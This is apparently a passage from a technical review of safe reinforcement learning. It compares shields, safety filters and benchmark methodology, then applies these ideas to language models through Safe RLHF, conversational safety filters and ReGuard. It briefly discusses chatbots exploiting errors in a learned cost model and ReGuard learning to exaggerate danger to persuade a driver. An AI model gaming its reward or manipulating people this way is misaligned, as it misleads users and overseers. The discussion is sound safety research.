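Shields work on a finite abstraction of the system. Oh and colleagues reserve the term "safety filter" for methods that work directly on the original system, which often has continuous states, and keep the system inside an invariant safe set. According to Hsu and colleagues, every such filter relies on a fallback policy, like the backup plan in predictive methods. The fallback may never take over, because the filter only has to keep open the option of using it.

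A shield can easily enforce rules about history, such as the three-second valve rule, because its automaton records past events. A filter can enforce such rules only if the state includes that history, for example as a timer. But a shield needs a list of discrete states, and Krasowski and colleagues note that the time to build its automaton grows exponentially with the number of states.

Filters avoid listing the states, but no algorithm can always find the least restrictive way to enforce safety. Könighofer and colleagues point out that this problem is undecidable in general for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Designers therefore settle for simpler dynamics or for a filter that blocks some safe actions.

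### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on reinforcement learning with hard guarantees during and after training, and sorted the methods by how they change the agent's action. In the earlier example of a car travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from an obstacle, the barrier condition requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s², and the maximum is 5 m/s². If the agent selects braking of only 1 m/s², its action must be changed to satisfy the condition.

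- Action replacement substitutes any safe action, such as full braking or a random value between 2.5 and 5.
- Action projection substitutes the closest safe action, which is 2.5.
- Action masking lets the agent choose only from values between 2.5 and 5, so it can't propose 1 at all.

The study compared these three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. It used five standard learning algorithms, with ten training runs each, and gave all three methods the same safe set. All three methods prevented every violation. In tests of the finished quadrotor policies without protection, three of the five algorithms had average violation rates of 94% to 96%, but a version of PPO with discrete actions had no violations.

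On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average across the algorithms. Projection intervened much more often. With soft actor-critic (SAC), for example, it changed 52% of actions in the final tests, while replacement by random safe actions changed 5%. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step.

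Their version of masking for continuous actions is at a disadvantage because the range of actions it allows must have the same midpoint as the full range. If the car can brake at anything from 0 to 5 m/s², the only safe range centred on 2.5 is the single value 2.5. Masking still scored highest with the TD3 algorithm, so the average ranking isn't reliable for every algorithm.

Agents that received a penalty for proposing an unsafe action performed best and needed the fewest interventions. In the larger of the two grid worlds used by Alshiekh and colleagues, however, only an agent without such penalties found the optimal path. In principle, a penalty does not change which behaviour is best, because the agent can avoid it by proposing a safe action itself. The disagreement is therefore about how well particular algorithms learn, and these experiments are too small to settle it.

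### What a perfect filter preserves

Krasowski and colleagues describe a frequent trade-off between safety and performance. For example, a faster car arrives sooner but is harder to stop. Oh and colleagues prove that a good enough filter does not make this trade-off any worse. They call their problem a safety-critical MDP:

maximise E[ Σ γ^t r(t) ] subject to P( s(t) is outside the failure set for every t ) = 1.

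Let Ω* be the largest invariant safe set, and let A_safe(s) contain the actions that are certain to keep the next state in Ω*. A policy meets the constraint from everywhere in Ω* exactly when it uses only these actions. A perfect filter φ turns each proposed action into the action that the system carries out. For every state s in Ω*, it must satisfy two conditions:

φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every action a,

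φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

The filtered MDP is the environment as the agent experiences it with the filter in place. When the agent proposes action a in state s, it receives the reward and next state that result from taking action φ(s, a).

The theorem assumes that Ω* is not empty, that training starts inside it, that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists. It then establishes the following:

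- The system stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the agent proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
- If a policy's value in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best possible, then the policy and filter together never fail, and their value is within ε of the best safe policy's.

Safety follows from the filter's first condition. Convergence follows because the filtered MDP is itself an ordinary MDP, although the usual requirements still apply, such as enough exploration. For optimality, Oh and colleagues compare the equations for the best value of a state in the two problems:

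filtered: V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[ V(next state) ] }

safety-critical: V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[ V(next state) ] }

As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) takes every value in A_safe(s) and no others. Both equations therefore optimize over the same actions. Since γ is below 1, they have only one solution, so the optimal values are equal.

In the toy reservoir, if an overflow counts as a failure, releasing is the only safe action, so a perfect filter replaces every proposal to hold water with a release. The agent then earns 6 a day, which is worth 60 in total and is the best that any policy without overflows can do. Always holding is worth about 98. The difference comes from requiring zero overflows, so no filter that meets this requirement can recover it.

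With this filter in place, both proposals earn a reward of 6, so the agent can't learn that one is dangerous. A policy that always proposes to hold is optimal in the filtered MDP, but without the filter it would flood the valley about seven days a year. The theorem covers the policy only when it is used with the filter.

The filter's second condition affects how much the agent can earn. Suppose the operator could also open the gate halfway, earning 8 a day with no risk of an overflow. A filter that replaced this action with a full release would still prevent every overflow, but the agent could earn at most 60 instead of 80, however long it trained.

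Oh and colleagues think this combination of an average reward and a strict constraint has the advantages of both. It works well when disturbances have a known bound. Without one, the set Ω* may be empty, in which case the theorem does not apply.

### Experiments with learned filters

Oh and colleagues tested filtered learning on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it drives around a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall. The car's sensors supply 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, too many to compute the largest safe set on a grid, so they trained neural networks to approximate the safety value of each state and to act as a fallback policy.

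Two filters use these networks. The value-based filter allows an action if the learned safety value is high enough. The rollout-based filter works like model predictive shielding. It simulates the fallback after the action, and allows the action only if the fallback safely slows the car almost to a stop within 100 steps.

The filtered agents learned with SAC. The baselines were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and CPO, which limits expected cost. Each method had five training runs, and the main comparison used 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

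No run with the rollout-based filter had any violations. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filtered agents earned nearly the same return, and CPO matched it only after much longer training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned the highest return, even compared with converged CPO. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast near a wall causes many collisions during ordinary exploration, and that the filter kept the agent from wasting time on them.

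These experiments do not confirm the theorem's optimality result, because neither filter has been proven perfect. Oh and colleagues describe the rollout-based filter as provably valid, because a stationary car is safe and the filter checks that the car can stop. But they do not show that it allows every safe action. If the learned fallback policy brakes badly, the filter will block actions from which a better driver could recover. The value-based filter has no formal guarantee even of safety.

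An unfiltered agent could in principle learn to do whatever a filtered one does, so its best possible return is at least as high. The filtered agent's higher score on Circle therefore suggests that unfiltered SAC had not found its best policy, and the filter may still have blocked useful actions.

The comparison also leaves out the work of building the filters. Training the safety policy took 2 million steps, 20 times the number allotted to Goal, and the violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. Leaving out this work is reasonable when a good simulator is available, and one filter can serve many tasks if the dynamics and the failure set stay the same. Without a simulator, the crashes might happen during the filter's training instead.

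### Turning a logical requirement into a reward

Designers can build the requirement into the agent's reward instead of overruling the agent. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to do this, one of which is to reward the margin by which a run satisfies a temporal-logic formula. If the requirement is to stay clear of obstacles, the run's margin is the smallest margin at any step, so designers can't calculate it by adding up the margins at each step. A run with margins of 5 m, 5 m and −1 m includes a collision but adds up to 9 m, while a run that stays 2 m clear for three steps adds up to 6 m.

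The other way is to turn the formula into an automaton that generates rewards. For the dam whose gate must stay shut until a siren sounds, the automaton records whether the siren has sounded and penalises the agent for opening the gate too early. The agent's state must also include this record. Recent work on such translations includes *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) and *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

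Translating a formula into a reward changes the definition of safety. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the agent learns to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, and that it can violate the formula during training unless designers also restrict its exploration. If the highest achievable probability is 70%, even the best agent has a 30% chance of violating the formula. No ordinary shield exists for such a formula, because no strategy is certain to satisfy it.

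Agents are also limited in what they can learn from data. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) is PAC-learnable if and only if it has a finite horizon, that is, if a fixed number of steps can always decide whether it holds. PAC-learnable means that an agent can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using an amount of data that designers can calculate without knowing the transition probabilities.

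Suppose an operator must choose between two gates for a reservoir that should never overflow. One gate never fails, and the other has an unknown probability p of causing an overflow each day. If the reservoir operates forever, the faulty gate is certain to cause an overflow, however small p is. If p is one in a million, 10,000 days of testing have only a 1% chance of revealing the fault. However long the test, a small enough p would probably go undetected. But if the requirement covers only 30 days, the faulty gate has a 99.997% chance of meeting it, so choosing it by mistake hardly matters.

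Some algorithms provably converge to a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability. This doesn't contradict the negative result, because a proof of convergence doesn't limit how much data the algorithm may need. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) does bound the amount of data, but only with some knowledge of the transition probabilities. In the example, if the operator knew that p was either zero or at least 0.001, about 4,600 days without a failure would be enough to accept a gate with 99% confidence.

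A shield avoids this problem because its abstraction already lists the possible failures. But someone has to supply that list, and no finite number of tests on the gates could show that p is exactly zero.

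## How do the definitions distort comparisons between methods?

Researchers comparing the safety of different methods have to choose what to measure, and each field tends to measure safety as it defines it. A method from another field can then score badly because its designers had a different goal. The scores also depend on how much information about the system each method is given before the test. A controller given the system's full equations has a large advantage over an agent that has to learn from its failures.

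### What the benchmarks count

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards, and each step with an unsafe contact normally adds a cost of 1. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the usual budget is an average cost of 25 per episode, the same as Tetteh and Fleming allowed. Safety Gymnasium, a newer collection, keeps this approach and adds tasks such as running under a speed limit. Both benchmarks therefore use the definition of safety from constrained MDPs. If researchers rank the policies within the budget by return, a policy that never touches a hazard gets no credit for being safer than one that touches hazards in 2.5% of its steps.

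A third suite, safe-control-gym, is closer to control theory. It simulates quadrotors and a cart that balances a pole, and records violations of constraints on the state and the actions. It also supplies the equations of motion to any method that can use them. Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning can therefore work on the same task, but they then compare a method that uses the equations with one that has to learn everything from samples.

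Formal methods had even fewer shared benchmarks when Könighofer and colleagues surveyed runtime enforcement in 2022. They found that experiments were hard to compare and that only "first traces" of a standard benchmark set existed. One cause is that the techniques have different mathematical foundations, so reachability methods, for example, are hard to compare with barrier functions. Another is that researchers usually measure properties such as computing overhead and the range of properties a language can express, but not how much unnecessary caution an enforcer imposes on a learning agent. Könighofer and colleagues did not think Safety Gym met the need for a standard benchmark, because its designers built it from the AI community's perspective. It provides a cost signal, for instance, but not the specification and abstraction that a shield needs.

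Even with shared tasks, researchers would have to agree on what counts as a failure. Three papers define failure differently when a robot falls over. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) counts it as a failure if a simulated two-legged walker tilts by more than 0.9 radians or its height leaves a set range. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao et al., 2026) similarly requires a four-legged robot to keep its body at a height of at least 16 cm. But the method in *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) is meant to protect a person standing near a humanoid robot, so it counts a fall as safe if the robot lands clear of the person. The robot learned to throw itself away from the person after a hard push, which would probably be a failure under the first two papers' rules.

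### Four comparisons

These three papers and a fourth propose methods that combine learning with some kind of protection:

- Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, train a filter that solves a small optimisation problem at each step, as predictive filters do. The filter learns the coefficients of the problem by trial and error, whereas a predictive filter derives them from a model.
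- FAITH learns a safety value for each action, much like the value in reachability analysis, and trains a neural network to correct the task policy's actions.
- Cao and colleagues propose AutoSafe, which blends the learning agent's action with that of a safe controller, as Guardrails did on the F-16. The safe controller's share grows as the system approaches a limit.
- Eisele and colleagues propose Dyna-SAuR, which learns a model of the system and trains a filter inside it. The filter avoids failures and also states where the model is unreliable.

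All four papers report that the new method did best on safety, but each measures something different.

| Paper and task | Safety score | Results | Did every method aim at this score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, balancing a pole with strong noise | Share of unsafe steps in 100 episodes | New filter 0%, neural-network filter 9.56%, model-based filter "fail", no filter 85.31% | Yes, apart from the unfiltered controller, but the model-based filter had an inaccurate model |
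| Zhang and colleagues, humanoid walking near a person | Share of 4,096 episodes with no violation | FAITH 99.95%, barrier-function filter 94.80% to 99.95%, no filter 80.37% | No, the unfiltered policy had no safety objective |
| Cao and colleagues, quadrotor flying to a target | Violations during training | AutoSafe 0, switching to a safe controller 50, barrier-function filter 877, Lagrangian method 262,756 | No, the Lagrangian method treats safety as a soft constraint |
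| Eisele and colleagues, cart-pole and walker | Failures during training | Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer than any baseline | No, one baseline limits failures only on average and another ignores them |

As with the drone policies, the share of unsafe steps does not determine the share of unsafe episodes. If every episode in the pole-balancing test ran for its full 300 steps, the neural-network filter's 9.56% could mean that 10 episodes were unsafe at almost every step, or that all 100 included about 29 unsafe steps each. Comparing this filter with FAITH would require knowing how the unsafe steps were distributed across episodes.

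### Different models

In the pole-balancing test, the simulator used the full equations of motion, but the model-based filter planned with a linear approximation, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. In one test where the cart had to follow a moving target, the controller broke a limit on 23% of steps without a filter and on 68% with the model-based one. This increase suggests that something was wrong with the filter's model or setup.

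The ranking changed on another task, controlling the water levels in four connected tanks, for which Yin and colleagues mention no mismatch between the simulator and the filter's model. None of the three filters allowed a violation, and when the controller was noisy, the model-based filter interfered much less than the others. At the highest noise level, its changes to the controller's commands (squared and summed over an episode) came to 9.3, compared with 25.3 for the new filter and 54.9 for the neural network. The results therefore support learning a filter when the available model is poor, but they don't show that learned filters are better than model-based ones in general.

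A third task raises doubts about how well the model-based baseline was set up. The system was a mass moving along a line, which a linear model describes exactly, and the noise affected only the commands that the controller proposed. If a filter's plans end in a set of states that the system can stay in, as backup plans must, it should never run out of valid plans. Yet at the highest noise level the filter again found none. Yin and colleagues blame the short planning horizon, but the purpose of the final set is to make a short horizon safe. Unless the solver had numerical problems, the set was probably not one that the system could stay in.

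Barrier functions also do badly in two of the comparisons. Cao and colleagues built their barrier baseline directly from the limits on the state, an approach with the same flaw as using the distance d alone for the braking car. They report that the baseline's optimisation problem often had no solution near a limit, and that more tuning might help. On the four-legged robot, the baseline had 17,502 violations during training, about nine times as many as an agent with no protection.

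Zhang and colleagues used a barrier function that assumed velocity could change instantly. They tested it on a mass with limited acceleration, where the reward pulls the mass towards positions outside the safe range. It kept 99.95% of episodes safe with a cautious setting and none with a permissive one. They also tested a barrier function that accounted for the acceleration limit. It kept every episode safe and earned a return of −219.40, slightly better than FAITH's −220.64 and almost equal to the best possible −219.37. FAITH had no model of the system, so nearly matching this second barrier function is more impressive than beating the simplified one.

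### Safe controllers and offline computation

AutoSafe starts with a safe controller and a region in which that controller should keep the system. Cao and colleagues calculate both from a model before training. The Lagrangian method has neither, so it has to learn what is dangerous from its own violations. The difference between 0 and 262,756 violations on the quadrotor therefore mostly shows the benefit of having a safe controller in advance.

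A more informative baseline is Simplex, which uses the same controller and region but switches abruptly from the learning agent to the safe controller. On the quadrotor, Simplex averaged 50 violations and a return of 17.5, while AutoSafe averaged no violations and a return of 740.8. Part of the difference in violations could be due to timing, because in the main experiments Simplex switched only at the edge of the region, while AutoSafe began to blend in the safe action earlier. In a separate test, Cao and colleagues found that switching earlier makes both methods more cautious. The difference in return is harder to explain by timing, and it supports their argument that abrupt switching disrupts learning. In a pole-balancing experiment where the task and the safe controller had different target positions, the Simplex agent's estimates of future reward became unstable and the agent stopped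 improving.

The humanoid comparison is unequal in a less visible way, because FAITH's walking policy was trained with its filter and could adapt to being corrected, whereas the barrier filter was added to a policy trained without it. When Zhang and colleagues trained FAITH's task policy without the filter on Safety Gymnasium's car-circle task, its return fell from 19.2 to 9.0. Some of FAITH's advantage on the humanoid could therefore come from training with the filter, which could also be done with a barrier filter.

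### Failures that nobody counts

Eisele and colleagues report at most one failure in each cart-pole training run with Dyna-SAuR, but their failure counts exclude the data collected to build the first model. They collected 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and 4,000,000 for the walker without safety constraints, using a stabilising controller with added noise and replacing every second action with a random one. Each later round of training adds 40,000 steps, so the walker's initial data equal 100 rounds. If one in 10,000 of the walker's initial steps had ended in a failure, the collection would have included 400 failures.

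The baselines had an equivalent advantage. One also received the initial data, and the other two practised for the same number of steps before the counting started. This makes the comparison fairer, but the count is still incomplete. Eisele and colleagues point out that the data could come from existing logs instead. That works for a factory with years of records, but a new robot has none, and its owner would have to pay for whatever broke during those four million steps.

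Yin and colleagues also trained their learned filter on violations, with a penalty for each one, but they report violation rates only for the finished filter. Violations during training do no harm in a simulator. Cao and colleagues count violations throughout training, which suits their aim of learning on real hardware, and they also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart-pole. If both papers reported "zero violations", a reader could easily miss that only one figure includes training.

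### Scoring a method on someone else's goal

A method that keeps its average cost per episode at exactly 25 meets the usual Safety Gym budget, but it accumulates 25,000 units of cost over 1,000 episodes. It looks much worse than a method that accumulates none, although it did what its designers asked. The same applies to the Lagrangian baselines of Cao and colleagues and Eisele and colleagues, and to CPO in the filtering experiments of Oh and colleagues. Counting every violation is reasonable if violations are what matters to the user. The result then shows that an expected-cost method is the wrong choice for that user, but not that the method works badly.

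Zhang and colleagues handled this better. On the car-circle task, they also ignored the budget and scored each method by the share of episodes with no violations. But their baselines included a method that aims to avoid every violation, and they adapted another, CRPO, to use a similar safety value instead of an expected cost. Their scores are still not comparable with other published results on the same task, because a policy with one unsafe step in every episode would score 0% in their test but easily meet a budget of 25.

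The opposite mistake is to judge cautious methods by their reward. Suppose one filter is designed only for dry roads and makes the car from the earlier example brake 40 m from the obstacle, while a second also allows for wet roads and makes it brake at 50 m. If researchers test both on dry roads only, the car never crashes and the second filter looks worse, because it slows the car earlier for no visible benefit. In a fair test, researchers would include wet roads, or at least mention that the second filter protects against them.

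FAITH would lose a comparison based on return alone. When Zhang and colleagues pushed the humanoid at the start of each episode, FAITH earned a return of 80, compared with about 115 to 123 for the other methods, because the robot gave up its balance to protect the person. FAITH had the highest share of safe episodes, 85.45%, but the most cautious barrier filter reached 84.52%. With 4,096 episodes per method, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four if the two methods were equally safe.

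When the robot failed, it intruded into the protected space by an average of about 15 cm with FAITH and 16.5 cm with the best barrier filter. This measure is a useful addition to the share of safe episodes, which treats a light touch the same as a heavy fall. However, the averages cover only the starting conditions in which every method failed, so adding a better baseline would remove some of those conditions and change every method's score.

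### What zero violations can show

If a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, and episodes are independent, the probability of n episodes without a failure is

(1 − p)^n.

The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 100 episodes without a failure, a policy's true failure rate could still be about 3%. After 1,000, it could be 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure. Even these figures assume that the test conditions match real use and that nobody changes the policy afterwards.

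The pole-balancing test had 100 episodes of 300 steps each. These steps do not provide the necessary 30,000 trials, because steps in the same episode are closely related. If the pole falls only from certain starting positions, 300 steps from a good position give no information about the bad ones. The sample size is therefore 100, and a filter that failed in 2% of episodes would have a 13% chance of a perfect score.

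In small tests, a method can also look safest by luck. Suppose researchers test eight methods for 100 episodes each, and each method has a 1% chance of failing in any episode. On average, about three methods will have no failures. If a new method is one of them, its developers could truthfully report that it never failed while most of the baselines did. Luck can also affect the choice between versions of a single policy. Zhang and colleagues test three late versions of each policy, keep the safest, and compute its final score on separate episodes. Reusing the same episodes would tend to make the chosen version look safer than it is.

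Testing one policy many times gives little information about the method that produced it, because another training run could produce a worse policy. To assess the method, the same formula can be used with n as the number of training runs instead of episodes. Three clean runs are consistent with up to 63% of future runs going wrong, five with 45% and ten with 26%. When Zhang and colleagues left out the data that FAITH normally gathers with its backup policy, the share of safe episodes averaged 84% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Those figures fit two nearly perfect runs and one that was safe only about half the time. If so, a single training run would probably have looked nearly perfect.

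### Proofs beside averages

Papers that compare methods from different fields often list a proof and a test result as evidence of the same thing. Yin and colleagues give a condition under which their filter keeps a system safe for any command the controller might propose. The condition applies to linear systems and assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem exactly. The filter's 0% violation rate comes from a pole-balancing simulation, which is nonlinear, and the filter normally stops after a fixed number of iterations, such as 10, whether or not it has found the exact solution. The proof and the test result are therefore about different systems, and neither supports the other.

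Checking the condition also requires the matrices of the linear model. The filter can learn without a model, but an engineer who wants the certificate has to supply one. A comparison that describes the method as both "model-free" and "verifiable" credits it with two advantages it can't have at the same time.

Random tests also rarely reveal what a worst-case proof adds, because they tend to miss rare failures. For example, 10,000 days of testing would probably miss a reservoir gate's one-in-a-million fault. Researchers can instead search for the worst disturbance, for example by training an opponent to cause failures. This can show the value of a worst-case guarantee, but it's unfair to a method designed only for good average performance unless the researchers also report how likely such disturbances are.

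### A fairer way to report

Readers could see most of these problems if papers reported a few more facts about each method. The table goes through these facts for the quadrotor comparison by Cao and colleagues, which is more open than most about its baseline setup.

| What to report | The quadrotor comparison |
|---|---|
| Which event counts as a failure, and whether the score counts steps, episodes or runs | The quadrotor leaves a flight area 10 m wide and 5 m high. The score is a total for each training run, which does not show how many episodes went wrong. |
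| What each method is meant to achieve | The paper distinguishes soft from hard constraints, but scores every method on total violations. |
| Which models, controllers and data each method receives | AutoSafe and Simplex receive a safe controller and a safe region. The Lagrangian method receives neither. |
| All failures from the first interaction, with training and the final policy listed separately | The total includes training, but there is no separate figure for the final policy. |
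| The number of independent runs, and an upper limit on the failure rate | There were five runs. Five without a violation leave room for violations in up to 45% of future runs. |
| Safety and return at several levels of caution | A separate test varies when the safe controller takes over. The main comparison uses one setting. |
| What any proof covers, and whether the tests stay within it | The proof for the safe controller uses a linear model. The simulated quadrotor is nonlinear, and Simplex had violations with the same controller. |

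Two further experiments would answer most of the questions this table leaves open. The first would run Simplex with several switching margins and plot its return against its violations, next to the same curve for AutoSafe. The second would start the Lagrangian agent from the safe controller instead of random actions. If AutoSafe still had a higher return at the same number of violations, the blending itself would probably be the reason.

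## Do these definitions work for language models?

In the terms used so far, a chatbot is a policy that observes the conversation and acts by giving the next answer. The other parts of the definitions are harder to apply. Engineers can measure a reservoir's level and compare it with the height of the wall. A conversation changes what someone believes and does afterwards, perhaps days later, and there is no comparable way to measure that change and no agreed limit on it. Researchers in all three fields have still tried to use their definitions for language models.

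### An average harm score

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) objected that a single score mixes two aims that often conflict, being helpful and avoiding harm. For example, a detailed answer to someone planning a crime is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

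They therefore had crowdworkers rank each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and labels trained a cost model C, whose score should be above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. The stated aim was to

maximise E[R] subject to C ≤ 0 for every answer the chatbot might give to any prompt.

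This is an almost-sure limit. Dai and colleagues considered it too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where the designer chooses d. This is a constrained MDP, and they solved it with a Lagrange multiplier.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Before the second and third, researchers attacked the latest version and added the prompts that broke it to the training data. The evaluation prompts included many attempts to provoke harm. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties for harm, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

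The improvement is large, and it was measured by people rather than by the cost model. But the constraint doesn't guarantee a rate anywhere near as low as 2.45%. In the constrained MDPs described earlier, costs were never negative, so a budget also limited how often things could go wrong. Here a harmless answer has a negative cost and can offset a harmful one. With d = 0, a chatbot meets the limit if nine answers in ten score −1 and the tenth scores +9, but also if nine in ten score +1 and the tenth scores −9, in which case 90% of its answers are harmful. Raising d pushes scores down, but unless the scores are bounded, no value of d caps the probability of harmful answers, even though Dai and colleagues describe d as a control on that probability.

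The training formula fits the score to predict how often annotators will rank one answer as more harmful than another, so the score doesn't measure the amount of harm either. If two answers differ by 2, an annotator should rank the higher-scoring one as more harmful 88% of the time. A mild insult and a rude one could differ by 2, and so could a rude insult and advice that gets somebody killed, if annotators rank both pairs equally consistently. An average of these scores is therefore hard to interpret.

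The score is also sometimes wrong. On test data from all three rounds, a combined cost model classified about 86% of answers correctly and ranked 70% of pairs the way people had. If its error rate is the same for harmful and harmless answers, among 1,000 answers of which 25 are harmful, it would miss three or four and wrongly flag about 138. So some harmful answers would get through even if every answer met the original aim of C ≤ 0. Training can make this worse, because it rewards the chatbot for finding answers that the cost model misjudges. Dai and colleagues partly countered this by collecting new labels in every round.

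Several later methods still limit the average cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which adds images, adjusts its multiplier using a moving average of the cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes HC-RLHF, which does. Like the outer of the two probabilities in a PAC guarantee, this guarantee accounts for the chance that the data are misleading, but it does not limit the harm in any single answer.

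RAD, a 2026 method from the same research group, constrains the whole distribution of costs through "dominance", according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). In the usual form of dominance, the share of answers above any given cost can't be larger than in a reference distribution. Harmless answers can't offset terrible ones under such a rule, but the reference may contain terrible answers too, and the costs still come from a learned model.

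### A conversation as a game

Safe RLHF scores one answer at a time, and Dai and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives an example of a danger that scoring single answers misses. A child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot suggests taking a bowl. The suggestion is fine on its own, but some turns later the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe chatbot would have specified a microwave-safe bowl at the start, just as a car must brake before a crash becomes unavoidable.

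Fisac also co-wrote *The Safety Filter*, and the proposal uses nearly the same method. The state has three parts: the world, the AI's internal representation of the conversation, and the person's beliefs and intentions. The failure set contains states that violate one of the person's critical needs, for example by leaving them injured, financially ruined or psychologically harmed. The person's next action replaces the disturbance, and a bound limits it to plausible behaviour. The AI plays a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the worst behaviour within the bound, and a safety filter replaces any answer after which the AI could no longer be sure of avoiding failure.

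The AI can't observe most of this. It doesn't know what the child believes about microwaves, and it may never learn that a remark hurt someone. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore distinguish the true failure set from an inferred one, which contains the situations where the AI judges that a failure may have occurred. Their theorem shows that the system stays out of the inferred set. If the AI misjudges a situation, the theorem can hold while the person comes to harm.

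They suggest four sources for the inferred set: rules written by designers, common sense extracted from a language model, direct feedback such as "I have a nut allergy", and needs that the AI infers from someone's behaviour. As evidence that a language model can supply common sense, they gave GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot helps a user make popcorn, and asked whether the user might have been harmed. GPT-4's output listed several possible problems: nobody had checked whether the bowl was microwave-safe, the plate on top might trap steam, and four minutes might be too long.

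Bajcsy and Fisac call this anecdotal, and it illustrates a second problem. If every hazard a model can name counts as a possible failure, hardly any cooking advice is safe. The bound on human behaviour raises the same difficulty. If the user might do anything, any sentence could lead to disaster, and the largest safe set is empty. Someone has to decide which mistakes a chatbot should expect people to make, and the answer should be different for a child than for a chef.

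### Experiments with outcomes

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, 2025) presents such a filter, ReGuard. It is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning to estimate how close the system will come to failure and to suggest a safer action.

In one simulation, a language model steered a car past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. When ReGuard steered, it failed on 18.8% of runs, compared with 13.2% for a policy with access to the true state. Five general-purpose models with no special training failed on 59% to 77%, though four of them date from 2024 and the fifth, GPT-5, ran with minimal reasoning.

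Two of the baselines are more informative about harm scores. Pandya and colleagues trained both to choose single actions that a judge had rated safe. The resulting driver failed on 16.2% of runs when the ratings came from the policy that could see the true state, and on 55.6% when another language model judged which actions looked safe. So in this task, learning from ratings of single actions worked well if the ratings already took later consequences into account, but a poor judge made the driver fail much more often.

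In another test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, itself a language model, whenever the driver was about to do something dangerous. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that listened only to advice that seemed urgent, it fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre in both cases, so it only had to find words that would persuade the driver. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that the person's beliefs belong in the state. It also raises a concern, because ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write its instruction in capitals, and there is no penalty for exaggerating the danger if collisions are the only failures.

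ReGuard also kept a shopping cart under a $50 budget from seven of eight starting points. The untrained version of the same small model succeeded from five, and GPT-4o from seven.

These results show that control methods can work through language when failure is defined outside language, as in these tasks, where the margin was always a distance or a sum of money. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that they need a simulator with reliable safety outcomes, which many uses of language models lack. For an ordinary conversation, the simulator would have to predict what people do with the advice they receive. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) think even basic terms such as stability need new definitions for neural networks, because control theory analyses systems with explicit equations, while a network's behaviour is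 implicit in what it learned from data.

### Proofs about a world model

Verification researchers Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that advanced AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification within the model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of violating the specification. They note that they use "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider do. They also want society to decide collectively how much risk is acceptable, which is close to the safety engineers' view.

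The proposal suits some of the work that language models do. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is translating a program from C to Rust, where the specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. They admit that this is difficult in general, but a program's behaviour at least has a formal definition.

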